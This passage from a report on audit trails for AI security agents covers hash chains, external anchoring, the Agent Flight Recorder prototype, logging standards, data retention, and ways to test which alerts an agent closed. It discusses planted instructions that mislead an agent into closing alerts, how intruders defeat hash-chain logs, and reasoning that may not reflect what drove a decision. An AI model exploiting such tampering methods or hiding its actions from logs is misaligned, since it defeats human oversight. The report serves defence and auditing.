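A model's stated reason helps a reviewer decide where to look and can expose an obvious error, such as a reference to a login that isn't in the log. But a model generates its explanation as it generates any other text, so the explanation may be plausible without describing what led to the decision. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts accepted many of the verdicts that Bono had reversed, even though no model's reasoning had produced them.

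Suppose the agent had instead closed the clerk's alert, explaining that the second address belonged to the company's expenses service. It might have got this from a list of known networks or from a message in which the thief claimed to be that service. A reviewer can test whether the message mattered by removing it from the stored evidence and running the case again. A model may answer differently each time, so the reviewer needs several runs with the message and several without it. If the agent closes the alert in 18 of 20 runs with the message and in 2 of 20 without it, the message probably led it to close the alert. This test needs the exact evidence, prompt and model, so it becomes impossible once the provider withdraws that model.

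Researchers disagree about whether to record longer reasoning. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. Its companion report on agents recommends that developers log how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out, arguing that its form varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may prohibit logging it.

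A SOC that can obtain the model's reasoning has good grounds to keep it for a while, because it may reveal a planted instruction that nobody had noticed. In the audit trail, the SOC should label the reasoning as model output and store it apart from the evidence. A planted instruction may have affected the model even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Chaining the records

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length. With a common one, SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash before it:

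h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and || denotes concatenation. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

If an intruder changes a refusal in record 1183 to "allow", the record no longer matches its stored hash. If the intruder also replaces that hash, record 1184 no longer matches its own hash, which the recorder calculated from the old one. Deleting a record from the middle of the log or swapping two records causes the same kind of mismatch.

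However, the formula contains no secret, so anyone who controls the log can falsify a record and recalculate every hash from that point on to produce a valid chain. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, rebuilding a chain of 200,000 records would take about ten seconds. Deleting records from the end requires no calculation, because the shorter chain is still valid.

| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | With a recent hash stored elsewhere |
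|---|---|---|
| Editing, deleting or moving a record in the middle | Exposed, unless the intruder rebuilds the chain | Exposed |
| Cutting off the end | Not exposed | Exposed, if the stored hash covers the missing part |
| Rebuilding the chain after an edit | Not exposed | Exposed, if the edited record is older than the stored hash |
| Never writing a record | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Writing a false record | Not exposed | Not exposed |

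### Separate access and outside anchors

A team can make it harder for an intruder to rebuild the log by separating control of the agent from control of the log. The agent gets no access to the log. The software that checks its tool calls may add records but not change or delete them, and the records go to write-once storage in an account that the agent's administrators can't open. An intruder then has to take over two systems. This adds little protection at a small company where one administrator has the password to both.

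Anchoring means regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the company's control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. The hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the cases. If the log later produces a different hash for the same record, someone has changed the log. Records written since the last anchor remain unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept that once an attacker fully controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can trust new entries, a limit Schneier and Kelsey described in 1999.

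Neither measure reveals an action that was never recorded. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells security monitoring, tested audit logging in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some of the changes they made to an agent's settings left no record, though they should have created audit events. Someone could have given outsiders access to an agent without leaving a record of the change or the conversations that followed. A supplier can fix such a gap, but the missing records can't be recovered.

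A SOC can check its audit trail for omissions by comparing it with a log that the SOC doesn't write. If Microsoft's cloud recorded 41 revocations under the agent's identity and the trail contains 40, one action bypassed the recorder. This works only if the agent has its own identity. Hugging Face's investigators made a similar comparison when they checked the intruders' logs against the company's platform records.

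### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype from September 2026, combines these measures. Its three developers work at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and the Vienna University of Economics and Business. For each action, the prototype records the request, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources the agent used, the software versions and, if another agent delegated the task, who asked for it.

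The recorder chains these events and divides them into groups, for example of 100. It hashes the events of a group in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, M_t, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With it, a company can prove that one record belongs to a group of 100 by disclosing that record and seven hashes, without showing anyone the other 99 records. The recorder then links the groups:

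R_t = H(M_t || R_(t−1))

R_t goes to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

The developers added the layers one at a time and then altered a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions:

| Recorder | Median time per event | Size per event | Edits and deletions detected | Alternative histories detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
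| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| All layers with anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because there was no later event to check it against. For the final column, the developers used a separate recorder to write a second version of the events, much as an intruder would rebuild a chain, and only the anchor detected it. The percentages come from ten positions, but they follow from how the hashes work, so a larger test would probably give the same result.

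The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes compared with the plain log. The paper describes the added amounts as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the system's totals. About one event in 100 took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction. That delay hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer.

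Anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The developers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the fees and the price of the currency. If the example SOC with 10,000 alerts a day wrote 20 records for each alert, it would pay about $4.60 a day for anchoring on the cheaper network and store about 100 megabytes of records a day. Copies of the evidence, at 20 kilobytes per record, would add 4 gigabytes a day.

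Most SOCs don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and concede that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on one. They didn't test the alternatives. A company that hires an outside SOC can name a timestamping service in the contract. The blockchain is more useful in a dispute between organisations with no such agreement, for example when one company's agents have broken into another's systems.

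Recording each part of an action in its own field may help investigators more often than the cryptography does. In one simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the policy field returned only the relevant one. The developers wrote both the attack and the searches, and a SIEM would have been a stronger baseline than a plain text log, so the gain in a real SOC may be much smaller.

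### Standards and one product's fields

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. Recording the messages is optional, with a warning that they probably contain personal data. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from the same project, also makes it optional to record the text of search queries and the list of retrieved documents. These defaults protect privacy, but a SOC that leaves them unchanged won't know what its agent read.

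TinyFish points out that the agent fields show a developer which software ran but don't show an auditor who authorised it or under what constraints. The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by August 21. Wang's article appeared on the website of TrueFoundry, which sells software for running agents.

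The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format for security events from different products. A team that converts its agent's records to OCSF can search them together with sign-in and firewall logs. The converted records will still lack details such as the approver or prompt version if the agent's software never recorded them.

According to Surapani and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre regards the integrity of audit trails as a gap and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. It doesn't specify which fields those logs should contain.

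Microsoft publishes the common audit fields of its Copilot products, which include Security Copilot:

| Part of the record | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Microsoft's common Copilot fields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Included | Included |
| Model | Requested and actual model | Name, version and provider |
| Material the agent read | Optional | List of files and messages, without their text |
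| Policy decision | None | Details when a policy blocks or restricts access |
| Approver | None | None |
| Rollback | None | None |

Microsoft's list also flags each file in which its software detected planted instructions. A missing flag is only weak evidence that a file contains none, since a Microsoft filter found only one of the 32 planted texts in Shah's test.

An administrator has to switch on logging for Security Copilot, according to separate instructions from Microsoft. The company's general page describes logging as automatic, so a team could easily assume it already has a trail. The audit log then holds information about each interaction, but the prompts and answers are in another tool with its own permissions and policies. Microsoft says the table analysts use to hunt through Microsoft 365 Copilot activity doesn't contain prompts or answers either. Before relying on these logs,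 a team can test them by asking the assistant a question and trying to reconstruct the exchange.

### Cases that involve several agents

The record of the clerk's case has a line for the investigating agent that requested the revocation. Without it, the trail would show two agents with valid identities but not that one had acted for the other. Timestamps can't replace this link, because two computers' clocks may differ by a few seconds, making the revocation appear to come before the request. Agent Flight Recorder stores the hash of the requesting agent's record, so a later change to the request would show. It can also mark actions that ran at the same time, so that a reviewer doesn't assume the one recorded first caused the other.

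Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for actions taken with valid credentials that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software. Only 28% of the organisations surveyed could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

According to Bengio and colleagues, whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents is responsible for keeping the agents' audit trails consistent. A SOC that buys agents from three vendors and connects them itself therefore has that responsibility. It could require every vendor to pass on the case number and request ID with each call.

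### Retention, personal data and secrets

Microsoft keeps Security Copilot's audit log for 180 days by default, but customers can keep it longer. In Mandiant's investigations, some intruders went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. With the default setting, a team that discovered such an intruder would no longer be able to find out why its agent had closed the first alert.

Keeping the full audit trail for years also creates privacy and security risks. The trail contains parts of employees' mail, and an intruder who read it would learn which attacks the agent overlooks. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on Google's guidance, warn that logs become targets and need their own protection.

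A SOC could keep the short records for two years and the copies of evidence for six months, with longer periods for open cases and legal disputes. After the copies are deleted, a reviewer can still see which log entries the agent used and which rule allowed its action, but can't check whether its conclusion was right.

Deleting text from a hash chain would break the chain, so the chain should contain only a hash of any sensitive text, with the text stored separately. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event's content with a separate key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of 1,000.

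The software calculates all the keys in a group from a single group key, so it can recalculate an event's key after the company deletes it. To erase one event, the company has to destroy or re-encrypt the group key without losing the events it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the EU's data protection law.

Even a hash can reveal personal data. If the hashed text is only a six-digit employee number, anyone with the hash can hash all one million possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing, and deleting that value along with the text, prevents this.

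Audit trails shouldn't contain passwords or session tokens. The clerk's record identifies her account and the log entries but omits the stolen token. Software has to remove such secrets before it writes the record, because write-once storage doesn't allow later corrections.

Planted instructions also remain in the stored evidence. Any second model used to summarise the audit trail will read them too, so it needs the same limits on its tools.

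### The trail as legal evidence

An unbroken, anchored chain can show that a record existed at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it. Someone who wants to use the record in court may also have to explain who collected it, where it was stored and who had access.

A signed approval has a similar limit. Surapani and colleagues explain that a signature proves that the holder of a key signed, but not that a person understood and intended what followed. If an incident lead signs "contain the intrusion" and the agent disconnects the payment server, the signature doesn't show whether she authorised the outage. A signature on one tool call with its exact target leaves much less doubt about what she approved.

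The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Surapani and colleagues note that use in a sensitive field, such as critical infrastructure, doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other technology. The duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

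### Checking the alerts an agent closed

The agent in the example SOC closes 9,781 alerts a day. Suppose analysts choose 300 of them at random and investigate them again from the stored evidence, without seeing the agent's verdicts. If they find no error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, or 98 alerts a day. The SOC receives only 20 real alerts a day, so this result doesn't rule out that the agent closed all of them. An agent that closed every alert without reading it would have an error rate of just 0.2%, and would pass the check about 55% of the time:

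0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

A larger sample doesn't help much. If the agent wrongly closes one real alert a day, analysts would have to investigate about 9,300 of that day's closures to have a 95% chance of finding it, which would leave little reason to use the agent.

Analysts can use the trail to find the closures most likely to be wrong. They could start with cases where every search returned nothing, cases that depend on text an attacker could have written, and cases that involve administrators. This finds more errors per hour than reviewing a random sample. But the error rate among these cases is a poor guide to the rate among the rest, so the team still needs to review some cases chosen at random.

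Testers can measure recall directly by planting attacks. For example, they could replay a test account's session token from a rented server and see whether the agent escalates the alert. An agent that closes every alert would fail the first test. If an agent catches all 60 of 60 independent planted attacks, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of attacks like them. If it catches 57, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 86% to 99%.

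At two tests a week, 60 tests take about seven months, and the SOC may have changed its model by then. The SOC can replay a set of recorded attacks whenever the model or prompt changes, and use the live tests to check the rest of the path, including whether an alert appears.

The agent must not have access to the list of planted attacks, and the test accounts need ordinary names and normal activity. One person on duty should have the list so that nobody isolates a working server because of a test. The tests cover only attacks the team has thought of, while a random sample may contain something nobody expected.

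When the agent misses a planted attack, the team can use the trail to find out why. If the agent never searched the Graph log, it may need a new instruction. If it searched but got an empty result, the query may be broken. If it received both of the clerk's log entries and still called the alert harmless, the team may need a different model or a rule that sends such alerts to an analyst.
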